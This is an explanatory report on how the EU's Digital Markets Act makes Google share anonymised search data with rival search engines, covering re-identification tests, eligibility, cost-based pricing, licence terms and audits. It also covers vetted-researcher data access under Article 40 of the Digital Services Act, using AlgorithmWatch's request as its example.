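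The European Commission says that 95% of users will be in groups of at least 29,000, while Ted gives 25,000. Both figures are far above the minimum. People who search in a minority language or from a thinly populated region are more likely to be among the other 5%.

**Mini-sessions.** The second query contains all of "numb fingers", so the two records form a mini-session. They get the same random label, and both take the later record's location and device type. This adds little risk because the second query already includes the text of the first. "Single men ghent" contains neither of the other queries, and she did not reach it by clicking a suggestion, so its record stays separate. In the AOL logs, all three would have had the same pseudonym.

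A recipient learns that someone in the Ghent region has numb fingers from cycling, or knows someone who does, and that someone in the same region is looking for single men. Nothing in the data shows that the same woman made both searches.

Google carries out all these steps itself. Lison and colleagues worried that a company reluctant to help its rivals could interpret the rules strictly and delete more than necessary. The final measures require Google to use publicly available software to detect personal data. Every quarter, it must also tell recipients what share of queries each measure and each detector removed or changed. That should make excessive deletion easier to notice, though recipients still won't see what Google deleted.

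### Google's alternative

On 18 May 2026, Google proposed another method that would keep the 30-user threshold but no longer discard all the queries that did not meet it. A language model would replace each of these with the most similar query that did, and attach a similarity score. Instead of exact times, the data would show only whether Google had served a result and whether the user had viewed, considered or clicked it.

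Google calculated from one week of Irish data that 20 to 30% of unique queries would remain in their original form. The Commission looked at 13 months of searches from the whole EEA, the most a recipient could hold at once, and got less than 10%. Rare queries accumulate over time, so the longer period gives a lower and more relevant figure.

The replacements could also change what people had asked. "Bus from dundrum to red cow" became "dundrum to red cow", which received a similarity score of 0.97 even though it no longer mentions a bus. A rival studying how people phrase such questions would see Google's wording instead of the user's. Further thresholds would leave fewer than 10% of unique queries with their metadata intact and remove 50 to 60% of the web addresses in the results. Rivals need those addresses to find pages missing from their own indexes.

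In March, Google suggested several smaller datasets, each for a particular use. The Commission said that Google never developed the idea, and that rivals would have had to reveal their plans to Google to get a suitable dataset.

### Google's test

Google's best-known evidence against the Commission is a test by its "red team", a group of hackers who simulate attacks. The team applied the measures in the April draft to one week of Irish search data, then tried to identify users. Google's scientist Vassilvitskii told Reuters that the team had succeeded "in less than two hours" (Carrier Management, 2026). Google also told Politico that it had matched some people to sensitive details such as pregnancy.

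According to the Commission, the testing as a whole lasted at least two months and involved 10 to 15 engineers, outside experts and a lot of computing power. The attackers already knew the dataset and worked without the security controls, logging and monitoring that recipients must have. Google re-identified "several" people. The Commission says Google chose worst cases, did not show that it could find a particular person, and did not identify users on a large scale.

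This can show that some records were still identifiable under the April draft, but not how common they were. An attacker who looks through a week of a country's searches for the most revealing ones will probably find something, and the two hours measure how long that took. Google has not published its methods, and Ted says Google mostly did not check whether its identifications were right.

In a week of search data from the whole EEA, Google found about 2,400 queries containing both a name and an exact address, before it applied the 50-user rule. That is a very small share of the week's searches, and some of the addresses may have been doctors' offices rather than homes. Most names in queries also belong to someone other than the searcher.

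The test was still useful. Ted writes that the Commission changed its measures whenever Google's experiments suggested a risk above the residual level. It removed the web addresses of ads, enlarged the regions and raised the minimum size of the metadata groups from 50 users to 1,000. The April draft had allowed areas as small as 3 square kilometres with at least 1,000 signed-in users, and had set no limit on the length of a mini-session. The two-hour result is therefore weaker evidence about the final measures than about the draft.

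### The Commission's experiments

Two outside experts tested the method for the Commission. They focused on the risk seen in the AOL case, that someone could work out which searches came from the same person. The Commission says they requested data on 11 February but got effective access only on 8 April, eight days before it published its draft. Google replied that it had never intended the computing environment involved for privacy testing, and that its own outside experts had used it without difficulty.

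In the first experiment, a language model suggested which searches from people with the same metadata belonged together, focusing on the most sensitive and revealing material. The experts then read the five most sensitive of 30,000 possible sessions. Many of the suggested groups were wrong, and none of the correct ones directly identified anybody. A real attacker would also be unable to tell which groups were correct.

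Choosing the most sensitive cases makes this a harder test than choosing five at random. But five is a very small sample, and the result depends on how well the model ranked the rest. The result makes an easy repeat of the AOL case seem less likely, though a better model or a more patient reader might still identify someone.

The second experiment measured how often an attacker would link searches correctly, depending on how similar they were and how many others they were mixed with. For searches on a related topic, with a similarity score between 0.3 and 0.7, the success rate in a group of 1,000 queries was as low as 10%. Below 0.3, it was close to that of a random guess. This is the more reassuring result, because an attacker builds a profile by linking unrelated searches, such as numb fingers and single men. The final measures require 1,000 users per group, not just 1,000 queries, so real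 groups will usually be larger.

Google found an error in the report's results for very similar queries. The report gave a success rate of 20% in a group of 5,000 queries, but that was the rate for a group of 50,000. The correct rate was about 50%. The Commission called this a clerical error that did not affect the findings.

The overall conclusion is probably right, but the corrected figure is not trivial. In a small group, an attacker would link very similar searches correctly about half the time. The searches "numb fingers cycling" and "numb fingers cycling gloves" reveal little more together than separately, but a longer series about one illness could gradually reveal a hospital, a job and a village.

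Google also criticised the experts for concentrating on queries in English and on links between searches made on the same day. The second criticism seems more important, because each record includes its date and recipients may keep it for 13 months. Someone who searches for an unusual subject every week therefore leaves a pattern that the experiments did not examine. The licence forbids recipients to look for such patterns, but the technical measures are supposed to provide most of the protection.

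### Unique queries made of common words

The main technical objection concerns single queries. Lison and colleagues point out that the method checks whether each word is common, whether the query is short and whether many people share the metadata, but not how many people made that exact search with that metadata, which may be only one. Olejnik's *The European Commission is turning Google Search into a privacy and national-security risk* makes the same objection and adds that 50 users in 13 months is a very low threshold for a service as large as Google. Both were writing about the April draft. The larger metadata groups in the final measures address part of the criticism, but the Commission left the tests for the query text essentially unchanged.

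The objection describes the method correctly. The woman's search for a physiotherapist may well be the only one of its kind, and Google would still have to share it. But a recipient who reads it cannot tell who she is. To recognise her, they would already have to know that she cycles in Ghent and has numb fingers, and then they would learn little new from the search. The blog post on unique queries argues more generally that a query may occur only once simply because language is varied.

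The argument is weaker for a query that combines a sensitive fact with a description of one person. Suppose a user types "pregnant music teacher contract" followed by the name of her village. Each word is common, the village has had more than 50 searches, and the query is short. Google hides her location within a region of at least about 150,000 people, but the query still contains the village's name. If the village has only one music teacher, a neighbour who works for the recipient could guess who she is.

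The neighbour could not be certain that the teacher made the search, since the head of the school or a relative might have made it. That uncertainty matters because the Commission's definition of risk requires identification "with high certainty". It would comfort the teacher less, because a correct guess reveals her pregnancy even if the neighbour is unsure.

Lison and colleagues would apply k-anonymity to the whole record, so Google could share it only if several people had the same combination of query and metadata. They mention a threshold of 11 people, which matches the maximum re-identification risk of 0.09 (about 1/11) that the European Medicines Agency accepts for medical data. If a record failed this test, Google would generalise it or swap parts of it with other records instead of deleting it.

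This would protect the teacher better, and a regulator could check it more easily. But if 80 to 90% of distinct queries come from one user each, Google would have to change or delete most of them even with a threshold of two. Lison and colleagues accept that their method would alter more queries than the Commission's, but argue that altered records are still useful. Google's May 2026 proposal was a version of that idea, and the example of the bus to Red Cow suggests how much meaning can be lost. Lison and colleagues also suggest treating queries that differ only in grammatical form as identical, which should preserve some rare queries with little loss.

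K-anonymity does not always hide what a person searched for. Wolters Kluwer's *Rolling with the Punches* (2026) notes that if everyone in a group has searched for the same rare illness, an attacker who knows that someone is in the group also knows that they searched for it, however large the group is.

Ted accepts that the Commission's method gives no mathematical guarantee against every attacker, and says that such a guarantee would be largely incompatible with useful data. The lack of a guarantee does not make the method unlawful, since the GDPR test is whether identification is reasonably likely. Whether the method meets that test depends heavily on how many searches resemble the music teacher's. The closest figure is Google's count of 2,400 names with addresses, but it does not include her search, which a detector of names and addresses would miss. An independent test on real data might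 produce an estimate, and the Commission has said that it could reopen the measures in response to such a test.

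## Who can get Google's search data, at what price and on what conditions

A company that wants Google's search data has to apply to Google, which checks whether the company is eligible. Before it receives any data, the company must also satisfy an independent auditor, sign a licence and accept Google's price. Google runs this process under the Commission's July 2026 decision, which sets rules for each step.

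### The eligibility test

The applicant must offer an online search engine to users in the European Economic Area (EEA). The search engine can be part of a broader service, so a chatbot that searches the web can qualify. The European Commission also requires a record in search or a lot of capital, and in either case some users:

- The company must have offered search in the EU for at least the last two consecutive years. If the company itself is less than two years old, it can instead show that it has raised more than €50 million in capital.
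- Its search service must have had at least 50,000 average monthly users in the EU over the past year.

An older company that added search only a year ago meets neither alternative in the first condition, however much money it has, so on a literal reading it has to wait to become eligible.

The other checks concern security and privacy. Google may reject companies under EU sanctions and companies controlled by a non-EEA country that poses a serious cybersecurity or data protection risk. According to PPC Land, the Commission gives four signs of such a risk: laws that make companies report software flaws to the state before anyone is known to have exploited them, independent evidence of that practice, a lack of effective courts and democratic oversight, and well-documented attacks by state-controlled hackers. If the applicant wants to process the data outside the EEA, the data must have essentially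 the same protection there. Google can also ask the Commission to exempt it from sharing with a particular company on public security grounds.

Google's earlier conditions also excluded companies that could not show they were financially viable and companies with a search engine optimisation business, which helps websites rank higher. Neither condition is on its current list.

### Four invented applicants

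| Applicant | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot company in Paris | Has offered web search in the EU since early 2024; 2 million monthly search users | Eligible |
| Start-up in Tallinn | Launched a search engine 14 months ago, when the company was new; €4 million in capital; 20,000 monthly users | Not yet eligible |
| University lab in Leuven | Studies how Google ranks health advice; has no search engine | Not eligible |
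| NGO in Berlin | Tests what chatbots tell people about elections; has no search engine | Not eligible |

The chatbot company qualifies if its ownership and its plans for storing the data raise no concerns. The threshold of 50,000 users applies to its search service, so people who use the chatbot without triggering a search may not count.

The start-up has too little capital and too few users to qualify for the data. In ten months it will have offered search for two years, so its capital will no longer matter, but it will still need to average 50,000 users over a year.

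Wolters Kluwer objects that the economic conditions shut out new companies with excellent technology and little money. The Commission accepts that some genuine newcomers will fall below the thresholds. It suggests that companies that get the data may sell better search results to smaller search engines, which could then grow. This would do little for a start-up that wants to build its own technology. Google wanted a higher user threshold, based on the smallest search engine that had qualified for the menu from which people choose a default. The Commission refused because the DMA reserves that menu for the "main" providers, while Article 6(11) gives access to "any" provider.

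The user threshold is easier to defend than the capital condition. Each additional recipient is another place the data could leak from, and a company with a few hundred users might want the data for something other than search. The threshold is also low, since 50,000 users is about one EU resident in 9,000. Having €50 million, however, does not show that a company will handle data carefully, and an auditor has to check that anyway.

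The lab and the NGO fail at the first step because neither provides a search engine, and Article 6(11) has no exception for research or work in the public interest. They could not easily get around this by launching a small search engine. It would have to be a genuine economic activity and meet the same thresholds. The licence would then let them use the data only to improve that search engine, so the lab still could not use the data for its study of health advice. The NGO would gain little because Google's dataset does not contain the answers of other companies' chatbots. Both would have to rely on the DSA instead.

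### Google as the judge of its rivals

The Commission has put Google in charge of screening companies that want to compete with it. According to the press release on the decision, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), this screening includes assessing whether sharing data with a particular company poses serious cybersecurity and data protection risks. Wolters Kluwer's post compares the assessment of foreign control to the screening of foreign investments. Public authorities carry out that screening with help from intelligence services and diplomats, which Google does not have.

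The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Comments on the Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026), a response to the April draft, warned that Google had discretion over applications, prices, contracts and delivery of the data, and an incentive in each case to make the sharing worse. The institute asked for a procedure to resolve disputes.

In the Commission's defence, most of the criteria are factual, such as when a company started offering search. The Commission also reviews the application form, and Google says it will respond to an expression of interest within seven days. Google has a legal reason to check transfers abroad, because the GDPR makes it responsible for the data it exports. But deciding whether a foreign state controls a company, and how dangerous that state is, requires judgement. The Commission already decides on exemptions for public security, so it could have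 kept this assessment for itself.

### What Google used to charge

Article 6(11) requires fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms but gives no formula for the price. FRAND is best known from patent licensing. A company promises FRAND terms for a patent that others need to follow a technical standard, such as one for mobile phones, and the parties often disagree about what is fair.

Google argued that a fair price depends on what the data are worth to the buyer. Its first programme charged per thousand distinct queries, at a rate that rose with the buyer's revenue from search in the EEA.

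| Buyer's annual search revenue | Price per thousand unique queries | Full EEA dataset, per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Below €50 million | €1.50 | About €1.6 million |
| €50 million to €500 million | €3 | About €3.3 million |
| €500 million to €1 billion | €6 | About €6.6 million |
| Above €1 billion | €9 | About €9.9 million |

These prices imply a dataset of about 1.1 billion distinct queries. A search engine with €20 million in revenue would have paid about €6.4 million a year for it, nearly a third of its revenue.

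Google looked for comparable products to base the price on, but acknowledged that there were no obvious ones. It tested several models, including a 25% share of the extra revenue that a buyer would earn in the EU. According to PPC Land, the highest resulting total was between $20 billion and $25 billion. The estimates varied so widely that value to the buyer gave little guidance on a fair price.

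The Commission also rejected the comparisons Google did use. One was syndication, in which a search company sells ready-made results to another. Buyers show those results directly to their users, and there are so few sellers that the price is probably inflated. Another was search data from the market research company ComScore, whose customers do not buy it to improve search engines.

### Cost plus a capped return

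Companies interested in the data argued that it is a by-product of people using Google, and that in a competitive market the price would fall to the cost of collecting and providing it. They pointed to the United States, where Judge Amit Mehta ordered Google in September 2025 to share search data with qualified competitors at marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more customer). PPC Land reports that his order covers data from Google's search index, which the DMA measures don't cover, but excludes data on ads. Google appealed in January 2026.

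The comparison with the American case only partly supports the rivals' position. The American court was remedying an illegal monopoly, while the Commission was specifying a duty without finding that Google had broken the law. That difference is a reason to let Google earn something from sharing its data. Most of the rivals opposed this, and some wanted the data for free.

The Commission chose a formula close to the rivals' position. Google may recover the incremental costs of sharing, meaning the added costs of preparing, anonymising, storing and sending the data. It may not charge for general overheads, legal disputes or the original collection of the data.

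Google may also add a return on the capital it needs for sharing, up to its weighted average cost of capital, which is roughly the average return its lenders and shareholders expect. If that were 9%, and Google had €4 million invested in equipment for sharing the data, it could add at most €360,000 a year.

Google can charge an additional margin if it shows that its own use of the data does not cover the cost of collecting them. It can also charge this margin if the recipient is about the size of a gatekeeper, with an EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years or a market value of at least €75 billion. Microsoft, which owns the search engine Bing, is that large. The percentage margin cannot exceed Google Search's operating margin, and small and medium-sized companies never have to pay it.

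*Comments to the European Commission Regarding Proposed Measures for Google Search Data* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argue that the pricing model is discriminatory and does too little to protect Google's incentive to invest. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing* (2026) argues that FRAND has produced a range of reasonable prices for patents rather than a single correct one. It criticises the cap on returns and the exclusion of Google's core investments, and favours regular reviews over fixed terms.

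The Commission answers that Google keeps all its incentives to innovate. This is fairly convincing for data collection, which Google would do anyway to run its search engine and sell ads. It is less convincing for future improvements to Google's results, because rivals will be able to learn from those too.

### A worked example

Recipients pay a fixed fee for one-off costs and a variable fee for recurring ones. Google splits the costs common to all recipients equally among them. It divides the common one-off costs by the number of companies that it has found eligible or that have started an audit within six months of the decision (by mid-January 2027).

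Google has not yet published a final price, so the figures here are invented. Suppose the sharing system costs €6 million to build and €2 million a year to run, including the permitted return, and five companies meet the January deadline. Connecting the chatbot company in Paris costs another €50,000 at the start and €30,000 a year.

| | Share of common costs | The company's own costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
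| Fixed fee, once | €6 million ÷ 5 = €1.2 million | €50,000 | €1.25 million |
| Variable fee, each year | €2 million ÷ 5 = €400,000 | €30,000 | €430,000 |

The company would pay €3.4 million over five years. It could spread the fixed fee over the contract, but would still owe the whole fee if it left early.

If a sixth company joined later, it would pay the same €1.2 million share of the building costs, and each company's share of the running costs would fall to about €333,000 a year. Google would then have collected €7.2 million for a system that cost €6 million to build, unless the Commission made it adjust the fee. If only two companies met the January deadline, each would owe €3 million towards the building costs.

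Because the common costs are split equally, a small search engine pays as much towards them as a very large one. Google's old rate for the smallest buyers was a sixth of its rate for the largest. The new system may still be far cheaper for small buyers, depending on Google's costs and how many others join.

### Does a low price give Google a reason to delay?

Wolters Kluwer's post argues that under cost-based pricing, Google benefits if the data arrive late or are less useful, because it will earn very little from the data and may lose users to the companies that receive them. By contrast, a patent owner who earns money from licences wants customers and is tempted to overcharge them.

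Google must give a company access within ten days of the company signing the licence and accepting the price. But the price is not due to be set until January 2027, and it could be set later if the Commission rejects Google's method for calculating it. Companies get no data in the meantime, whereas patent licensing has ways to grant access while the parties settle the price.

The same post also criticises the lack of an independent auditor of Google's costs. When EU telecoms regulators capped what companies could charge each other for connecting calls, they built their own cost models and made the companies keep separate accounts. For search data, the Commission relies on Google's figures. It can audit Google's costs and order a new calculation, and recipients can ask for a non-confidential version of the existing calculation, but Google will always know more about its costs than anyone else.

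A higher price would probably not have solved the problem of delay. Google found only one licensee at its own prices, and even €9.9 million a quarter is little compared with what a successful rival could cost it. Most rivals could not afford a price high enough to make Google eager to share. Deadlines and the threat of fines are more likely to work. The lack of interim access is a more serious weakness, especially now that Google has gone to court (Euronews, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*, 2026).

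### What the licence allows

Recipients may use the data only to improve search, for example by adjusting their ranking, finding pages missing from their index or suggesting better queries. They may not use it for advertising, consumer profiling or systematically copying Google's results. Google may also forbid recipients from answering a user's query with results taken directly from the dataset.

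A chatbot company may use Google's data to improve the system that finds web pages for its answers, but not to train or fine-tune a general-purpose AI model. This could be awkward because in many chatbots the general-purpose model writes the search queries. To improve those queries with Google's data, the company would probably need a separate, specialised model. Before deploying any model trained on the data, the company must test whether the model reproduces records in a way that could identify someone.

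The other main conditions are meant to keep the data from spreading or identifying people:

- Recipients must process the data in a segregated environment, a closed system in which nobody can combine them with other datasets or copy them elsewhere. Subcontractors have to work there too.
- They may not try to identify users or work out which searches came from the same person, beyond the short groups of searches that Google provides. An attempt is a breach even if it fails.
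- They must delete the data after 13 months. Google's earlier licence allowed a year.
- They may not pass any of the data on to a third party.
- They must encrypt the data, limit who can see them and log every access.

Google is not allowed to add its own conditions to these data protection terms. On its programme page, Google tells applicants that it has to "provide personal data to recipients". This is accurate for the names of people whom others have searched for, but it also repeats Google's objection to the whole method.

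### Audits of the recipients

Before a company receives the dataset, an independent auditor must confirm that it has realistic written plans for improving its own search technology with the data. The auditor's report, called a Level 1 report, also covers whether the company's controls on the use and security of the data are well designed. A chatbot company that buys all its search results from someone else and doesn't plan to stop would presumably fail, even if it met the eligibility test.

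A Level 2 report then checks whether the controls work in practice. The first is due within six months after the company starts processing the data and may be based on three months of operation. Later reports are annual and cover at least 12 months. The April draft would have allowed 15 months between the Level 1 report and the first Level 2 report, and Google asked for six months. Google also wanted the right to trigger an extra audit if it suspected, in good faith, that there had been a breach. In the final system, the Commission can order an extra audit.

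The auditor must give "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence, so reporting that nothing suspicious turned up would not be enough. Auditors must take existing security certificates into account where they overlap with the audit, and they examine only the parts of a company that handle the data or plan its use. PPC Land still expects the rules to favour companies that already run search infrastructure. For a small search engine, the segregated system and the yearly audits could well cost more than the data.

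### Trying the data first

Google's programme page offers eligible applicants three samples:

- Sample A is free and has 1,000 rows. The version in Google's earlier programme contained only 58 distinct queries, too few to show whether the data would be useful.
- Sample B has up to 10 million artificial queries, for a fee. Applicants do not need an audit.
- Sample C is 5% of the actual dataset, also for a fee. Applicants need a Level 1 report first.

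A company therefore has to pay for an audit before it can use a large sample of actual searches to decide whether it wants the data. This is hard to avoid, since Sample C carries the same privacy risks as the full dataset, on a smaller scale. Google says the samples are available from 16 November 2026, although the Commission's timetable had them due in September.

### Could researchers benefit indirectly?

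The university lab in Leuven might try to work with a search company that already has the data. The company could not send the lab any records, but it could hire the researchers as subcontractors to improve its search engine inside its segregated environment. They might be able to publish a better ranking method they developed there, as long as the paper revealed no data. But the company could not let them study whether Google favours bad health advice, since that is not a permitted use.

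Researchers cannot get the samples either, because Google offers them only to eligible search companies. Sample B would be a poor basis for research anyway, because its queries are artificial and a surprising pattern might come from how Google generated them rather than from anything people did.

Testing the anonymisation is the most promising possibility, since the Commission has said that independent evaluations could lead it to change the measures. The Knight-Georgetown Institute had asked for regular tests by independent experts with access to the data. It argued that Google has an interest in results that justify stricter rules, and recipients in results that justify looser ones. The tests need not delay access, because they could run while recipients use the data.

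However, the Commission has not given outside researchers a general right to the data for this purpose. A recipient cannot invite them to try to identify users, because the licence forbids such attempts. Researchers who want to test the method on the real data would therefore need to work with Google or the Commission, as the two outside experts did before the decision.

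## Non-public data for vetted researchers under the Digital Services Act

The university lab in Leuven cannot get Google's search data under the DMA, but it can ask for non-public data under Article 40(4) of the DSA. A public authority, not Google, would decide whether the lab qualifies, which data it gets and on what terms. The lab would not have to pay Google, since neither Article 40 nor the Commission's detailed rules provide for a fee. The rules offer the lab better terms than a search company gets, but nobody seems to have received any data yet. The procedure opened on 29 October 2025, and regulators had not approved any applications by mid-September 2026.

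AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation that investigates automated systems, applied on the first day. It wants to know whether AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's results page, stop people from visiting the websites below them. According to its paper *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, newspapers and expert organisations are already losing visitors, and producing reliable information may stop being a workable business. AlgorithmWatch's head of tech research, Oliver Marsh, said in its press release that the request covers "how many people are still visiting websites after searches" and how many stay on Google and read the summary.

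This was AlgorithmWatch's second attempt. It had sent its first request, about chatbots and the European elections, on 17 February 2024, the day the DSA became fully applicable, but the Commission had not yet adopted the detailed rules. The Commission adopted them in July 2025, and they took effect that October, 20 months after the first request.

### What the research must be for

Vetted researchers may use the data only for research that contributes to detecting, identifying and understanding systemic risks in the EU, and to assessing the adequacy, efficiency and effects of the measures that providers take against those risks.

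AlgorithmWatch's request fits the first purpose fairly well, because the DSA includes media pluralism among the fundamental rights that a service can put at risk. The second purpose could also apply. AlgorithmWatch says Google claimed that it would not show AI Overviews for news or political topics. In September 2025, AlgorithmWatch easily got them for searches about the German government, and several named Olaf Scholz as chancellor months after he had left office. In later tests, it got fewer overviews on politics. If Google was deliberately limiting them, researchers could use internal data to check how well that worked.

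The DSA joins the two purposes with "and", so a strict coordinator might expect a project to serve both. The European Commission's delegated regulation, which contains the detailed rules, refers in one recital to studying systemic risks "or their mitigation". This suggests that one purpose is enough, though a careful applicant would still try to cover both.

Regulators have their own, stronger right of access. Under Article 40(1), the Commission and the Digital Services Coordinator of the country where the provider is based can demand any data they need to check compliance with the DSA. Under Article 40(3), they can also make the provider explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms, which researchers cannot do. Regulators may use what they get only to monitor compliance, so a coordinator could not demand data for itself and then pass them to AlgorithmWatch.

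### Who can become a vetted researcher

Article 40(8) has seven conditions. The researchers must:

- belong to a research organisation, as EU copyright law defines it;
- be independent of commercial interests;
- disclose who funds the research;
- be able to keep the data secure and confidential and to protect personal data, and describe how they will do so;
- show that the data and the period of access are necessary and proportionate, and that the results should serve the purposes above;
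- carry out the research for those purposes;
- commit to publishing the results free of charge within a reasonable time.

Researchers outside universities can also meet the first condition. According to Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 40 DSA*, a set of answers for applicants, a civil society group can count as a research organisation if it conducts scientific research mainly to support its public-interest mission. AlgorithmWatch could qualify on that basis, but would have to show that it does scientific research and not only campaigning. Journalists and corporate researchers may also apply, though few will have the necessary affiliation.

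The second condition requires applicants to be independent of commercial interests, so disclosing one is not enough. In autumn 2025, AlgorithmWatch joined other NGOs and media industry associations in a complaint about AI Overviews to the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's Digital Services Coordinator. A coordinator might ask about these allies, because newspapers have a financial interest in visitors from Google, but a joint complaint does not by itself give AlgorithmWatch a commercial interest.

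To meet the funding condition, applicants must name each funder, give the amount, nature and duration of its contribution, and mention any grant applications that are still pending.

Necessity is probably the hardest condition to argue. Applicants must first consider whether public data would be enough. If they could get the same data elsewhere, they have to explain why they need them from the platform, for example because the other source is unreliable. Only Google can count clicks across all its users. AlgorithmWatch could record volunteers' browsing, but the group would be small, and people who volunteer for an organisation that criticises algorithms may not search like everyone else.

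Researchers do not have to be based in the EU, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a media scholar's notes on a keynote in Hamburg by Katrin Weller. Weller works at GESIS, a German social science institute that advises applicants. She also said that applicants need a data management plan and have to follow international information security standards. A large university may have staff for this, but a small NGO may have to pay someone.

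### From application to reasoned request

Researchers apply through an online portal run by the Commission. Each application covers one service, so AlgorithmWatch would need a second one to compare Google with Microsoft's Bing. Researchers request vetted researcher status and the data in the same application, and the status is valid only for that project.

Researchers can apply to the coordinator in their own country or in the country where the provider has its EU base. AlgorithmWatch sent its request to the Bundesnetzagentur. Because Google's EU base is in Ireland, the Bundesnetzagentur could only make an initial assessment and forward the file to Coimisiún na Meán, which makes the final decision. AlgorithmWatch does not have to apply again in Ireland, because a forwarded application counts as an application to the Irish regulator under the *Broadcasting Act 2009* (Law Reform Commission's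 official edition, 2009). Coimisiún na Meán encourages researchers in the EU to apply in their own country because it expects a lot of applications.

The deciding coordinator has 80 working days to rule on an application after researchers submit it. For AlgorithmWatch, this period ended in late February 2026. The coordinator can take longer in justified cases if it gives the researchers its reasons and a new date, and the regulation sets no limit on the extension. Likely reasons include a transfer of personal data outside the EU or a possible risk to the EU's security.

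If the application succeeds, the coordinator sends the provider a reasoned request, which summarises the project and sets out the terms of access and the dates on which access must begin and end. The coordinator also publishes an overview on the portal, so later applicants will be able to see what has worked, although the first applicants have no such examples.

If the application fails, the coordinator must explain why. Neither Article 40 nor the delegated regulation sets out an appeal for rejected researchers, who would have to rely on national law.

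### How Google could object

After receiving a reasoned request, the provider has 15 days to ask the coordinator to change it. There are only two permitted grounds:

- The provider does not have access to the data.
- Giving access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of the service or in the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets.

In either case, the provider must propose another way to give access or other data that would serve the same purpose. The coordinator then has 15 days to decide.

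Google would find it hard to use the first ground against AlgorithmWatch. Its dataset for rival search engines already covers searches with AI Overviews and the clicks that follow, so Google clearly records them. It could make a different argument, that it has never calculated the particular figures AlgorithmWatch wants.

Google would more likely invoke trade secrets, because figures on how AI Overviews change people's behaviour are commercially valuable. But the coordinator has to consider how likely and how serious the harm would be, and whether the terms of access already reduce it. According to the delegated regulation's preamble, commercial considerations are a reason to change how researchers get data, perhaps with stricter security, but not to refuse it automatically. Google might offer percentages instead of absolute numbers, or let AlgorithmWatch work with the figures only on a closed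 system. Percentages would probably be enough to study whether people still visit websites, but not to estimate how many visits newspapers have lost.

A provider that disagrees with the coordinator's decision can ask for mediation within five working days. The coordinator may decline, and it may invite the researchers to take part. The mediation must begin within 20 working days of the provider's request and last no more than 40 working days. The provider pays the full cost. If the mediation fails, the coordinator's decision stands.

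| Step | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Initial assessment, if the researchers apply at home | Their national coordinator, without binding the other one | Within the 80 working days |
| Vetted status, data and terms of access | Coordinator in the provider's country | 80 working days, which it can extend |
| Change to the request | The same coordinator, if the provider asks | 15 days to ask, 15 to decide |
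| Mediation | Provider and coordinator, if both agree | 5 working days to ask, 20 to begin, 40 to finish |
| End of access | Coordinator, by setting a date or by stopping access early | The date in the reasoned request |

The process would last about eight months if every step took the full time allowed and the coordinator did not extend its deadline. AlgorithmWatch's request was more than ten months old in mid-September 2026.

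A provider can also go to court before, during or after mediation. According to an article by the law firm Matheson on Mondaq, a legal commentary website, a platform can use an amendment request to dispute which data it must share or how. If it believes that the researcher is not entitled to any data, it may have to challenge the reasoned request itself under the appeal rules in the Irish Broadcasting Act, which have tight time limits. A lawsuit about the first few requests seems quite likely, because each side will want to know how far the law goes.

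### The terms of access

The coordinator sets the terms for each project under the DSA, whereas under the DMA Google drafts the licence, within the Commission's measures, and calculates the price. The coordinator must consider Google's trade secrets and security, the interests of Google's users and any terms Google has suggested, but the suggestions do not bind it. It may also consult data protection authorities and independent experts.

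The researchers might receive the data through a secure transfer and store them on their own systems. For sensitive data, the coordinator can require a secure processing environment, a closed system run by the provider or a third party, where researchers can analyse the data but cannot take them away. The operator must give each researcher an individual login, record who has used the system, and provide enough computing power for the project. The computing requirement matters because a provider that hosts the data could otherwise obstruct a large study by making the system slow.

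Once the coordinator has set the terms, the provider cannot add its own conditions on how researchers process personal data. Unless the reasoned request provides for it, the provider also cannot hinder the research by imposing rules on storing or deleting the data or by forbidding standard analytical software. The provider must give researchers the documents they need to understand the data, such as codebooks, which explain each field, and changelogs, which record when the system changed. AlgorithmWatch would need a changelog to tell whether one week's fall in clicks followed a change to AI Overviews.

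According to Coimisiún na Meán, vetted researchers cannot share the data with colleagues outside the approved team or use it in a second project. They must apply again if someone joins the team or they want access for longer. The coordinator can end access early if it finds, after an investigation, that the researchers no longer meet the conditions, but it must first let them respond.

Vetted researchers are not allowed to show the data to the reviewers of their papers either. This will make surprising results difficult to check. If AlgorithmWatch found that AI Overviews had halved visits to news sites, and Google disputed the analysis, other researchers would have to apply for the same data and might wait months to get it. The coordinators could help by quickly processing applications to repeat an approved study, but the delegated regulation has no fast track for them.

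### Data catalogues

Applicants have to describe the data they want, including its format and scope, which is difficult when they have never seen the company's systems. *Data Access for Researchers Within Digital Platforms* (2026), a policy brief from the digital rights organisation Global Partners Digital, lists this requirement among the main obstacles, along with slow vetting and narrow interpretations of who counts as a researcher.

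Every provider of a VLOP or VLOSE must publish a data catalogue describing the data researchers can request, their structure and the provider's suggested terms of access. It should in particular include data on the risks the provider has identified in its yearly assessments and on its measures against them. The catalogue does not have to be complete, and researchers can request data that are not in it.

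Providers have interpreted this duty very differently. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) compared catalogues published from November 2025 onwards. Google and Meta mostly link to existing datasets and interfaces. TikTok, Amazon and Temu have tables that favour numerical measures. The fashion retailer Zalando offers the widest range, including tests of new features and documents on content moderation. Its rival Shein describes its data so vaguely that researchers may be able to argue for access to more than Shein intended.

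Weller called the catalogues "underdeveloped and highly superficial" in September 2026, and said that GESIS was about to launch a website to monitor them. She also pointed out that outsiders know less about the data inside search engines than inside social networks, so search researchers have to guess more. AlgorithmWatch had to guess almost everything because it applied before these catalogues came out, but its question is simple enough to ask without knowing Google's names for the relevant fields.

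An incomplete catalogue can do harm even though it is not binding. A coordinator may ask more questions about a request for data outside the catalogue, and a cautious researcher may not request such data at all.

### What counts as "data"

Neither the DSA nor the delegated regulation defines the "data" that researchers can access. Annabell calls the word a floating signifier, a term from political theory for a word to which different groups give their own meaning. She examined ten submissions, covering 15 of the 25 services then designated, to the Commission's late 2024 consultation and found that companies generally preferred narrow meanings. Booking.com and Amazon argued that the word should cover only raw quantitative datasets, while X objected to giving researchers raw data. Meta argued that providers should not have to create new data, for example by building tools to record something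 they do not yet record.

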